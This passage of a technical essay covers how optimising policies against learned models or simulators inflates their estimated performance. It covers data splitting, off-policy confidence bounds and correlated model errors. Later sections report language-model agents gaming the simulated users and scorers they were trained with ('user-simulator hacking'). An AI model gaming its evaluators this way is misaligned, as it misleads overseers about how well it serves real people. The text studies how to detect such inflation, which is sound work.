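In the earlier example with five logged tries of each shortcut, the optimiser picked one with no recorded collisions, which had an in-model cost of 0 and a true expected cost of 2. Suppose the engineer has another five tries of every shortcut as a validation sample. The chosen shortcut's collision rate in this sample averages 0.2, so the estimated cost averages 2, matching the true expected cost. But one time in three, the chosen shortcut has no collisions in the validation sample either, and the estimate is 0. The split removes the bias, but the estimate still has a standard deviation of 1.8 collisions.

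A smaller bias can remain after the split because V̂ depends nonlinearly on the transition estimates, which enter its formula through a matrix inverse. In the earlier example where the first collision ends the run, this nonlinearity lowered the predicted chance of a collision from 0.89 to an average of 0.63 with five tries. The bias shrinks quickly as the sample grows. With 100 tries, it is about 0.012 and the standard deviation is 0.054. With 1,000 tries, the bias is 0.0012 and the standard deviation is 0.017.

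Mannor and colleagues prove that, in general, the bias falls in proportion to 1/n and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples of the least-sampled state-action pair that the policy uses. In a reasonably large validation sample, random noise therefore causes more error than the remaining bias.

### The mail-order catalogue study

Mannor and colleagues tried the procedure on the records of a mail-order women's clothing company. The data covered about 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations, each of one customer over one mailing period. At every mailing date the company decided which customers would get a catalogue, which cost about 65 cents to send. The researchers described each customer by the time since the last purchase, the number of items bought and their average price. They divided each measure into four levels, which gave 64 states.

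They treated the model fitted to all the data as the truth. With a discount factor of 0.98 per mailing period, the company's historical policy was worth $28.54 per customer in that model and the best policy was worth $33.59, averaged equally over the 64 states.

They first looked at the historical policy, which involved no optimisation. They divided the data into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations and fitted a model to each. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, close to $28.54, and had a standard deviation of $0.97.

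The bias was much larger for optimised policies. When the calibration sample was 1% of the data, or about 1.6 million observations, the training model overstated the policy's value relative to the evaluation model by an average of 6.3% of the optimal value. That is about $2.12, or 42% of the $5.05 that the company could gain by moving from its historical policy to the best one. With an error that large, a company could easily have misjudged whether a new mailing system was worth its price.

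With 20% of the data for calibration, the average bias was between 0.4% and 1.8%, depending on the discount factor. These are some of the results, as percentages of the optimal value:

| Discount factor | Average overstatement | Standard deviation over 100 random splits | Average loss from choosing a policy that was not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.19% | 1.45% | 0.64% |
| 0.900 | 1.66% | 1.25% | 0.84% |
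| 0.950 | 1.83% | 1.44% | 0.96% |
| 0.980 | 1.59% | 1.42% | 0.87% |
| 0.996 | 0.42% | 1.85% | 0.38% |

The standard deviations are about as large as the averages, or larger. If the differences are roughly normal, about 13% of splits would show no overstatement at a discount factor of 0.98, and about 41% would at 0.996. An analyst who splits the data once and sees no drop in value therefore has little evidence that the bias is absent.

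The last column shows a loss that splitting the data cannot recover. Errors in the calibration sample lead the optimiser to a worse policy, and a validation sample can only provide an unbiased estimate of how well that policy performs.

The study measured only sampling error, because the "true" model used the same 64 states as the others. If purchases depend on something those states leave out, such as the season, all the models contain the same mistake. Mannor and colleagues warn about a closely related case, in which analysts assume a particular formula for how people behave and fit its parameters to the data, as they often do. If the formula is wrong, the errors are correlated across the two samples, and the procedure does not remove them. Two neural networks with the same architecture and inputs may share errors in the same way.

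### How to divide the log

The proof requires independent samples, so an engineer should normally assign each whole trajectory to one side of the split. Steps from the same trajectory share conditions that the recorded state may omit, such as a wet floor or a worn tyre. If a trajectory's steps are divided between the two sides, the same conditions bias both the model used to train the policy and the model used to evaluate it.

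This leak can be large even when the shared conditions matter little at each step. Suppose the log for each policy contains several trajectories of 100 steps, and the engineer puts 50 steps from each on either side. Suppose also that the shared conditions contribute a tenth as much variance to a single step's cost as the independent noise does. Averaging over 50 steps divides the variance of the noise by 50 but leaves the shared part unchanged. For normal errors, the share of the original underestimate that remains in the validation estimate is

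0.1 / (0.1 + 1/50) = 0.83.

Splitting by whole trajectory would reduce this share to zero, provided that the trajectories are independent of each other.

In the 2007 study, Mannor and colleagues sampled individual observations to satisfy the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The same customer could therefore appear in both samples, and a split by customer might have shown a larger bias. An earlier version of the work, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), kept each customer's history whole. With 0.66 million transactions per segment, the standard deviation of the estimated value was 6.4%, compared with 3.4% for subsamples of about the same size in 2007. This comparison is rough because the two papers put very different values on the historical policy ($5.88 and $28.54), but a larger standard deviation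 with whole histories is what one would expect if a customer's transactions resemble each other.

The engineer also has to decide how to divide the data between calibration and validation. A larger calibration sample tends to produce a better policy, while a larger validation sample gives a more precise estimate of the policy's performance. Mannor and colleagues suggest choosing the split by experiment, which is reasonable as long as the engineer does not try several splits and then report the most favourable estimate.

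The two needs are connected, because a safer policy takes fewer validation episodes to certify. Suppose the limit on the collision rate is 10%, and the engineer wants the estimated rate plus 1.64 standard errors to stay below it. If the policy's true rate is 8%, the engineer needs about 500 validation episodes for an even chance of certifying it. If better training reduces the true rate to 5%, about 50 episodes are enough. These figures assume that each validation episode is as informative as a run of the new policy itself, which is rarely true of old logs.

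A study of free software trials shows the drawbacks of both splitting the data and not splitting it. In *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials*, Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani (2020) used an experiment in which a software company randomly gave 337,724 new users a free trial of 7, 14 or 30 days. They fitted several statistical models to choose the best trial length for each user. Two of these, the causal tree and the causal forest, sort users into groups and estimate the effect of trial length in each group. With *honest splitting*, the model forms the groups from one half of its data and estimates the effects from the other half. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues found that this led to worse policies and did not use it. The effects of trial length were small, and honest splitting left each stage with only half the data.

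This result concerns a split inside the training procedure. The researchers did hold out a separate test set to evaluate the finished policies, and it made a great difference. The table shows the estimated increase in subscriptions compared with giving everyone 30 days:

| Policy | Increase in the training data | Increase in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days for everyone | 4.34% | 5.59% |
| Personalised, lasso | 7.97% | 6.81% |
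| Personalised, boosted trees | 8.98% | 6.17% |
| Personalised, linear regression | 8.21% | 4.83% |
| Personalised, random forest | 18.67% | 1.32% |

The random forest produced by far the best policy on the training data, but on the test data its policy was worse than giving everyone seven days. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues caution against comparing the two columns directly because the two groups of users differ. The seven-day policy provides a baseline for that difference, and its estimate was slightly higher in the test data, so ordinary differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the random forest's fall of 17 points.

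### Cross-fitting and repeated splits

A single split trains on only part of the data and evaluates on the rest. *Cross-fitting* uses every trajectory for both purposes. In the simplest version, the engineer trains a policy π_A on half A and evaluates it on half B, then trains π_B on half B and evaluates it on half A. The final estimate is the average:

½ [ Ĉ_B(π_A) + Ĉ_A(π_B) ].

With K folds, the engineer leaves out each fold in turn, trains a policy on the others and evaluates it on the fold left out. Each of the K estimates is free of the selection effect because, as before, the policy was trained without the data used to evaluate it.

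But the average describes the training procedure more than any one policy. Suppose π_A has a true cost of 6 and π_B a true cost of 14. Cross-fitting estimates their average, 10. If the limit is 11, the procedure appears to meet it even though π_B exceeds it.

The cross-fitted estimate applies to the installed system if engineers install both policies and pick one at random at the start of each run, because the expected cost of this mixture is exactly the average of the two policies' costs. Most engineers would prefer to retrain a single policy on all the data, but that leaves no unused data to evaluate it. The retrained policy is probably better because it has learned from more examples, but the cross-fitted estimate does not guarantee that its cost is within the limit.

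Random splits also produce unstable choices when the log is small. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, studied how to choose among training algorithms and their settings. Their method splits the data randomly into training and validation halves several times. For each split, it trains a policy with every algorithm and estimates the policy's value on the validation half. It then picks the algorithm with the highest average estimate and uses it to train a policy on the full dataset.

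They prove that in some problems a single split picks the wrong algorithm with a probability that stays above some fixed level, while the average over more and more splits picks the right one with a probability approaching 1. In their construction, trajectories with high rewards are rare, and one half of the data may contain none. Rare accidents create the same difficulty, because every policy may look safe when the validation data contains no accidents. If a large log contains three collisions, an even split leaves none in the validation half about one time in eight, and a split that puts only 20% of the log in validation leaves none there about half the time.

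In the experiments, five random splits usually selected better algorithms than ordinary cross-validation. The numbers below are the true average rewards of the policies after retraining on all the data:

| Task | 2-fold cross-validation | 5-fold cross-validation | 2 random splits | 5 random splits | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moving objects | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
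| Tutoring, 200 students | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Sepsis treatment, 1,000 patients | 0.74 | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |

All of these tasks were simulations, so the researchers could measure the true rewards. They attribute the poor results of five-fold cross-validation to its small validation sets, which each contain only a fifth of the data. Random splits can overlap, so using more of them does not shrink the validation sets. The advantage of repeated random splits over a single split shrank as the simulated sepsis dataset grew from 200 to 5,000 patients.

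Repeating the split averages out the random variation from how the data are divided, but not from which trajectories are in the log. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their repeated-split method also does not accurately estimate the final policy's value, because that policy is trained on the whole dataset.

### Testing a policy on recorded outcomes

An engineer can also use the held-out log without fitting a second model to it. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. Their algorithm uses the training set to pick one candidate policy, then uses the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's reward. It returns the candidate only if this bound reaches a minimum the user has set. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

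With a cost limit d, the engineer would approve the policy only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is at most d. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses such a test for safety, with an upper bound from a one-sided t-test. If the bound is valid with probability 1 − δ, the test approves a given unsafe policy with probability at most δ. The cost estimates of policies that pass are still too low on average.

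The bound comes from reweighting the recorded trajectories. As Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain, each trajectory gets the weight

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

which is the product over all steps of the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. A trajectory that the new policy would produce twice as often as the old one counts double. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the estimate does not depend on a learned model that could be wrong. The engineer does need to know the old policy's action probabilities, and the environment must not have changed since the log was made.

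The disadvantage is that the weights multiply over time. Suppose there are two actions at every step. The old policy chose each with probability 0.5, and the new policy chooses one of them with probability 0.9. The average squared weight is then 1.64 after one step and 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800, after 20 steps. Dividing the number of trajectories by the average squared weight gives a common measure of how much information is left. By this measure, 100,000 recorded trajectories carry about as much information as five runs of the new policy. If the new policy chose that action with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, they would carry as much as about 82,000 runs.

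Thomas and colleagues met the same problem in a simplified version of the mountain-car task, in which a weak car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Episodes lasted 20 steps and returns lay between 0 and 1. A single weighted return could in principle reach about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, although the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316 and the average was 0.191. They calculated 95% lower bounds on the new policy's expected return by four methods:

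| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Their new inequality | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are useless because the return cannot be negative. They depend on the largest value that a weighted return could take. The new method caps weighted returns at a threshold, which it chooses using a twentieth of the data. It then calculates the bound from the rest, so that the choice of threshold does not bias the result.

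Cutting off large values can only lower an average, which is cautious for a reward but not for a cost. To bound a total cost that lies between 0 and M, an engineer should therefore first convert each trajectory's cost into a score of 1 − cost/M. If L is the lower bound on the average score, then M(1 − L) is an upper bound on the average cost. The same conversion helps when the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. The log has no outcomes for those actions, so reweighting leaves them out and underestimates any quantity that cannot be negative. Reweighting the costs directly would treat untried actions as if they had zero cost.

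The optimizer's curse can still affect the choice of candidate. When the training set was small, Thomas and colleagues found that their search tended to pick policies that were predicted to pass the test easily but then failed it. The test kept this error from leading to an unsafe installation, but the method then returned no policy. They reduced the problem by searching only among mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and using cross-validation to choose how far to move from the old policy.

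A learned model can reduce the variance of reweighting. *Doubly robust* estimates start from a model's predictions and reweight only the differences between those predictions and the recorded outcomes. If the old policy's action probabilities are known and that policy tried every action the new one may take, errors in the model do not bias the result. The model can be fitted to the training data, as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out, which leaves the whole test set for the correction. In that paper's mountain-car experiment, safe policy selection achieved much larger improvements with doubly robust estimates than with plain reweighting. Selection with plain reweighting could not accept policies that differed much from the old one.

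*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) instead proposes approximate confidence intervals based on learned models, because reweighting can require impractically large amounts of data. This brings back the risk that systematic errors in the model will bias the estimate. When the task is long and the new policy differs greatly from the old one, the engineer may have to choose between a precise estimate that could be biased and an unbiased one that is too noisy to use.

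### Reusing the validation sample

The proof for a single split assumes that the validation sample is not used to choose the policy. In practice, engineers often train many policies with different algorithms, settings or random seeds, evaluate them all on the same validation sample and keep the one with the lowest estimated cost. This brings back the optimizer's curse. If M candidates are equally good and their validation errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too low by σm_M on average, where σ is now the standard error of a validation estimate. The bias is 1.87 standard errors for 20 candidates and about three for 540, the largest number of algorithms and settings that Nie and colleagues compared.

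The bias is usually smaller than in the training model, because the optimiser there compared far more than 540 policies. But the engineer may not notice it, since each estimate comes from data that its policy never trained on. Retraining a policy after it fails a test and retesting it on the same data creates a similar bias.

The simplest solution is to train the candidates on one part of the data, choose among them on a second, and test the final choice once on a third. If there is too little data for that, a stricter confidence bound can account for the number of comparisons. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) divides the allowed error rate δ by a number L in its safety test, which is the usual correction for L comparisons. With δ = 5% and 20 comparisons, the margin grows from 1.64 to 2.81 standard errors.

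Thomas and colleagues explain why such corrections are needed. If an algorithm tests two policies on the same data and each test wrongly approves an unsafe policy with probability at most δ, the chance of at least one wrong approval can be as high as 2δ. They also proposed a version of their algorithm that runs repeatedly as new data arrive, and stated that its error probability over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ, capped at 1. At δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing, though the actual error rate may be much lower. If the rounds were independent, the bound would be 64%, but Thomas notes that nobody has shown that this bound holds when the rounds share training data.

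*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) accepts this risk and reuses test data in later safety tests because larger test sets give narrower confidence intervals. In its experiments, the error from this reuse could be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming that the environment never changes. This trade-off is reasonable for a few tests in a changing environment, but it does not justify choosing among hundreds of candidates on one validation sample.

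### When the same data can serve twice

Choosing and evaluating a policy on the same data, called *double dipping*, is sometimes harmless in large samples. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) discusses results for experiments in which each person receives one treatment and the analyst wants to know how much the best policy in a class improves on a baseline policy. The analyst can learn and evaluate a policy on the full dataset and still get valid confidence intervals for this improvement in large samples if the data are independent draws from one population, the policy class is simple enough and there is a unique best policy.

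Uniqueness matters because it lets the bias shrink faster than the standard error. Take the earlier example of two policies with independent normal errors. If their true costs are 12 and 13, more data soon make it almost certain that the engineer picks the better one, so selection no longer distorts the estimate. If both cost 12, the engineer keeps picking whichever policy has the more favourable error:

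| Amount of data | Standard error | Bias when the costs are 12 and 13, in standard errors | Bias when both cost 12, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 4 times as much | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 16 times as much | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

When policies are equally good, the bias shrinks as the dataset grows, but the confidence interval shrinks just as fast. An upper bound that should hold 95% of the time then holds 90% of the time for two equal policies, 60% for ten and less than 1% for a hundred, however large the dataset. Two almost equal policies have the same problem until the standard error is well below the difference between them.

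Ties between policies are common. Whitehouse and colleagues give the example of patients who do not respond to a treatment. Treating them or not makes no difference to the outcome, so many policies can be equally good. Ties also arise when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side or do two independent tasks in either order.

The condition on the policy class also fails easily. In the free-trial study, users' recorded characteristics could combine in 987,840 ways, almost three times the number of users in the experiment, and a policy could assign any of three trial lengths to each combination. Although the data came from a large randomised experiment, double dipping made a gain of 1.32% look like 18.67% for the random forest. Policies based on large neural networks can be at least as flexible.

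A cost limit creates another difficulty, because the large-sample result applies to the quantity being maximised, not to the constrained cost. Suppose a robot earns more reward by driving faster, and the true cost of speed v is simply v. The model estimates every cost with the same error e, so it predicts v + e. An optimiser that must stay within the limit d chooses v = d − e, whose predicted cost is exactly d. If e is normal with mean zero, the true cost exceeds the limit for half of all datasets, even though the policy class is very simple and the best policy is unique. A confidence interval around the estimated cost would be valid, but it would always extend above d. To get a policy that can be certified as meeting the limit, the engineer has to train against a stricter one.

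Whitehouse and colleagues propose a method that does not need a unique best policy and also works when the experimenters adjusted the treatment probabilities during the experiment. It goes through the data in order, learns a policy from the people seen so far and evaluates that policy on the next person, so no person's outcome is used to evaluate a policy it helped to train. Like cross-fitting, the method averages over many policies. But the researchers prove that, for policy classes of limited complexity, the learned policies approach the best one fast enough for the average to give valid confidence intervals for the best policy's improvement.

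The method was applied to an experiment on job assistance in Jordan. Its estimates of the benefit from personalised assistance were generally more conservative than those of an earlier analysis by Caria and colleagues, which had assumed a unique best policy, but they still showed a benefit for Syrian refugees. The proof covers one decision per person, so it does not directly apply to a policy that makes a long series of decisions in a learned model.

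## What does a separate evaluation model catch, and when are real outcomes needed?

A second model removes the selection bias completely if its errors are independent of the training model's errors, which is the condition required by the proof for split data. Two models of the same system rarely have independent errors, because they usually share data, assumptions or both. The remaining bias is proportional to the correlation between their errors.

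### How much bias remains

Suppose K policies have the same true cost C. The training model estimates the cost of policy i as C + Aᵢ, and the evaluation model estimates it as C + Bᵢ. The errors Aᵢ have standard deviation σ_A and the errors Bᵢ have standard deviation σ. All errors are normal with mean zero, and errors for different policies are independent. Let ρ now be the correlation between the two models' errors for the same policy. (An earlier calculation used ρ for the correlation between two policies' errors in one model.)

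The optimiser picks the policy with the lowest estimate in the training model, so that policy's training error averages −σ_A·m_K, where m_K is again the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. On average, the evaluation error follows the training error along a straight line, as the cost error followed the score error earlier, here with slope ρσ/σ_A. Multiplying the average training error by this slope gives

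E[evaluation error of the chosen policy] = −ρσ·m_K.

With 100 policies, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the evaluation model underestimates the chosen policy's cost by 1.25 on average. The training model's standard deviation cancels out.

If both models have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives these averages for 100 policies:

| Correlation ρ | Underestimate in the evaluation model | Difference between the two models' estimates |
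|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 0 |

An engineer can observe only the difference between the two estimates. A large difference is strong evidence that the optimiser exploited the training model, but a small one could mean either that there is little bias or that the two models share nearly all of it. At ρ = 0.9, the estimates differ by only 0.25, although the evaluation estimate is 2.26 too low.

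The engineer cannot work out ρ, the correlation between the two models' errors, from the models' estimates alone. Suppose the true costs of many policies vary with a standard deviation of 1 and the two models' errors are independent, also with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a correlation of 0.5. They would have the same correlation if all the true costs were equal and ρ were 0.5. To tell these cases apart, the engineer needs the real costs of at least some policies.

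Adding more evaluation models does not remove the bias if each has the same correlation with the training model. Each underestimates the chosen policy's cost by ρσ·m_K on average, so their mean does too. Averaging only reduces the random variation around that biased value.

The formula also leaves out any error that is the same for every policy. If both models underestimate every cost by 3, comparing them will not reveal the error.

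### What makes two models err together

Split each model's error for a policy into a part that both models share and an independent part of its own. If the two models are equally accurate, then

ρ = (variance of the shared part) / (total variance of the error).

Anything the two models have in common can add to their shared error. Models trained on the same log reproduce its chance results, such as a dangerous shortcut that happened to produce no collisions. Models with the same architecture tend to smooth out the same details. Two video models fine-tuned from one pretrained base may both keep its mistakes about how objects slide, even if the fine-tuning recordings differ. If a collision sensor misses light contacts, any model trained on its readings will learn to predict no collision when contact is light. If careful operators never drove fast on a wet floor, both models have to extrapolate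 to that case.

To compare the possible changes, suppose that 10% of the error variance comes from the random training seed, 30% from which trajectories were in the data, 20% from the model family, and 40% from coverage gaps and wrong cost labels. These shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that each change makes the corresponding errors fully independent.

| How the evaluation model differs from the training model | ρ | Remaining bias with 100 policies |
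|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 0.9 | 2.26 |
| New seed and a separate part of the log | 0.6 | 1.50 |
| New seed, separate part of the log and new model family | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| All of these, plus new data that fill the gaps and independent cost labels | 0 | 0 |

A fresh log from the same careful operators would not count as new data here, because it would be equivalent to another split of a larger log.

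A larger log of the same kind can increase the bias in the evaluation model. Suppose both parts of the log grow tenfold, so that sampling variance falls from 30% of the original total to 3%. The underestimate in the training model falls from 2.51 to 2.14, but the underestimate in the evaluation model rises from 1.50 to 1.76, because the optimiser now selects more strongly on the remaining errors, most of which both models share. Data splitting alone therefore becomes less useful as the log grows, unless the new data also reduce the shared errors.

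### Early designs

Researchers first used additional models mainly to decide when to stop training. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) trained policies in an ensemble, a group of models of the same environment, and compared six stopping rules. Two stopped training after a fixed number of updates, either 5 or 50. The others used the return in the training rollouts, a single model's prediction, the whole ensemble's predictions, or the policy's real performance.

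The ensemble rule performed well across the test environments. A fixed number of updates also worked, but only if the researchers had chosen the right number. Stopping according to real performance was too cautious to be the best rule. The method collects new data with each improved policy, and under this rule the policy explored too little, which led to a worse model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to guide training than about how to estimate the final policy's performance. The ensemble's members had also helped to train the policy, so they were not strictly separate evaluation models.

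Muratore and colleagues used fresh simulators in their stopping rule. Their algorithm, SPOTA, works as follows:

1. Draw a set of simulators with random physical parameters and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets of simulators. On each set, train a reference policy that starts from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators that the reference policy trained on, with the same starting states and the same random noise.
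4. Record how much better the reference policies do, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average advantage by resampling these differences.
5. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and start again.

Here the optimizer's curse makes the test more cautious. Each reference policy was optimised for the simulators used in the comparison, so it looks better than it is, and the test overestimates the candidate's shortfall on average. In the catapult example with 30 sampled simulators, Muratore and colleagues estimated a shortfall of 4.97 metres, when the true shortfall was 4.23 metres. However, with ten reference policies and equally large sets of simulators, the check leaves only one eleventh of the simulated data for training the candidate.

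They tested the resulting policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a single simulator with fixed parameters solved both tasks in simulation but failed in 38 of 40 real trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. Most policies trained with randomised parameters worked on the real machines. These included policies from another algorithm, EPOpt, so the experiment supports randomised training more than it supports SPOTA's stopping rule. SPOTA's guarantee covers only simulators drawn from the same distribution, so it does not account for errors in the equations of motion they all share.

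Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tested independent evaluation more directly in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*. They studied *Q functions*, neural networks that predict a policy's total future reward from a given state and action without simulating the steps in between. They repeatedly improved a policy using a Q function, then updated the Q function for the new policy using the same data.

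In an experiment with a simulated running robot, researchers saved policies at various points in training. For each one, they trained a new Q function from scratch on separate data from the same logging policy. They then compared both the original and new Q functions with returns from actual rollouts, starting from 1,000 logged states and actions. The original Q functions overestimated the returns, while the independent ones did not show the same bias. However, the independent functions' squared errors still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the logging policy.

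Both kinds of Q function used data from the same logging policy and so had the same coverage gaps, but those gaps were not enough to reproduce the overestimation. This result is encouraging for data splitting, although it covers only one task. The original training method also passed each Q function's errors on to the next, whereas the independent Q functions started from scratch. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new data and how much from the fresh start.

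### Agents trained with simulated users

Language-model agents, which handle requests by writing messages and calling software tools, often train in conversations with another language model that plays the user. This simulated user acts as the training model because it determines what happens after each of the agent's messages. Researchers can easily have a different language model play the user during evaluation.

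Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with customer-service agents in *LOGIGEN*. Software scored each conversation by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, so the simulated user was the only part of the evaluation that depended on a language model's judgment. They trained agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, then tested them with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1. They trained one version with the user's temperature set to 0.1, which made its replies very predictable, and another with it set to 1.0, which made the replies vary more.

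The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training and kept its high scores when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in testing. When GPT-4.1 played the user, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied user earned lower rewards in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent. Zeng and colleagues call the problem *user-simulator hacking*. For example, an agent may learn phrasings that lead a particular language model to give extra hints.

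An engineer who tested only with the training user would have missed the decline. The test with GPT-4.1 shows that the agent had specialised in DeepSeek-V3.2's habits, but it doesn't measure how well the agent would serve people, because GPT-4.1 is also a simulated user. Zeng and colleagues' main result, a 79.5% success rate on the benchmark τ²-bench, also comes from conversations with DeepSeek-V3.2, which had played the user in training.

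Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested with nine simulated users that had played no part in training the agents. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and two with MIMESIS, a model that they had built from human conversations to imitate real users. One of the MIMESIS agents also learned from coaching notes based on the simulated user's reactions. Averaged over eight environments, the agents scored as follows:

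| Training | Lowest score with any of the nine users | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as the user | 24.51 | 27.59 | 26.10 |
| MIMESIS as the user | 27.21 | 31.10 | 29.54 |
| MIMESIS with coaching | 29.72 | 32.53 | 31.09 |

The three agents ranked in the same order with all nine users, so the ranking does not depend on the quirks of one simulator. The absolute scores are less certain because the nine users, which include two Claude models and a successor to GPT-5.5, may have much in common with each other and with the users in training. The comparison also omits the agents' scores with their own training users, so we can't tell from it how much training had inflated those scores.

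### A gap that simulators share

A comparison with real people shows how similar the simulators' errors can be. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the same benchmark. They then ran the same agent, GPT-5.2, on the same tasks with 31 language-model simulators in place of the people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

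The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. They tended to provide all the necessary details at once and rarely got annoyed. 29.0% of people's messages were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Four simulators that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty following the role-playing instructions, because these simulators did not behave much like people either.

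The agent's true failure rate is 36.4%, but the estimate from the most favourable simulator is 22.2%. If the limit were 30%, the agent would pass in simulation and fail with people. Nobody in this study optimised the agent against the simulators, so the error came from the shared offset that the formula leaves out, not from selection. An engineer who compared several of the overly easy simulators would have found that they broadly agreed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement across simulators "cannot replace a human check when the claim is about real users".

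The size of the gap varied between simulators. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each group. GPT-4o's rates differed from the human ones by 9.6 percentage points on average, while separate batches of people differed from each other by 8.1. But without the human data, nobody could have known which simulators came close. Making a simulator more realistic is also difficult. When the researchers used their findings to write a prompt meant to make GPT-5-mini more lifelike, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

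Phan and colleagues report an even larger gap for a GPT-5.5 agent, which succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of tasks when three leading language models simulated the users. They compare this with 63.6% for real users, the same figure Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that result, part of the gap comes from the stronger agent rather than the simulators.

Neither of these comparisons tested an agent after optimising it against a simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained one copy of a small assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another copy with a version of that model fine-tuned on real users' messages. For evaluation, they fine-tuned a separate simulator on conversations from a later period. They also had 283 people write texts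 with pairs of assistants and pick the better reply at each turn.

| Test | Assistant trained with the role-playing simulator | Assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in score with its training simulator (out of 100) | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| Gain in score with the separate simulator | 11.9 | 21.7 |
| Win rate against the untrained assistant, judged by people | 50.6% | 58.1% |

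The separate simulator reduced the role-play-trained assistant's apparent gain by 40% and correctly ranked the other assistant higher, which people preferred in 57.3% of direct comparisons. But it still showed a gain of 11.9 points for the role-play-trained assistant, which people liked no better than the untrained one. If its true gain on this scale was close to zero, about 60% of the false gain carried over to the separate simulator, which would correspond to ρ = 0.6 if both simulators' errors were equally large.

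That figure is only a rough guide, because the people worked on three kinds of writing task while the simulators covered many topics, and a score does not translate directly into a win rate. Still, shared errors are a likely explanation. All the simulators were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model, and the same two language models scored the conversations both in training and in the tests with other simulators. When Suh and colleagues used real conversations and three different judges, the role-play-trained assistant won 55.4% of comparisons with the untrained one, which is much closer to the human result. An evaluation that changes the simulator but keeps the scorer can miss whatever the policy has learned about the scorer.

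### Using real episodes to eliminate policies

Real trials are expensive, so models can help decide which ones to run. Ariq and Ahmad's method, RAVEL, first ranks all the policies by their returns in the learned model. It then tests the most important pairs of policies in the real environment and eliminates a policy only when real outcomes show that another is better. These outcomes must not have been used to train the model or the policies.

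For each test, RAVEL runs both policies from the same starting conditions, in reality and in the model. It records how far each policy's real return differs from its return in the model, then uses the average differences to correct the model's comparison. Suppose the model predicts returns of 90 for policy 1 and 80 for policy 2. In real episodes, policy 1 falls short of its predicted return by 20 on average and policy 2 by 5. The corrected returns are 70 and 75. Policy 2 is ahead by 5, so if the margin of error is 3, RAVEL eliminates policy 1.

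The correction is unbiased however wrong the model is, because the model's error for each policy appears once in the prediction and once, with the opposite sign, in the correction. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the margin. If the real and predicted differences between two policies never disagree by more than B, the margin after n tests is

B·√( 2·ln(2K(K − 1)N/δ) / n ),

where K is the number of policies, N is the maximum number of tests per pair and δ is the allowed probability of any error. This margin covers all pairs and all stages of testing at once, so the engineer can choose each new test after seeing the earlier results. With probability at least 1 − δ, RAVEL never eliminates the truly best policy. The guarantee no longer covers the full set if the engineer discards a policy because of its model score alone.

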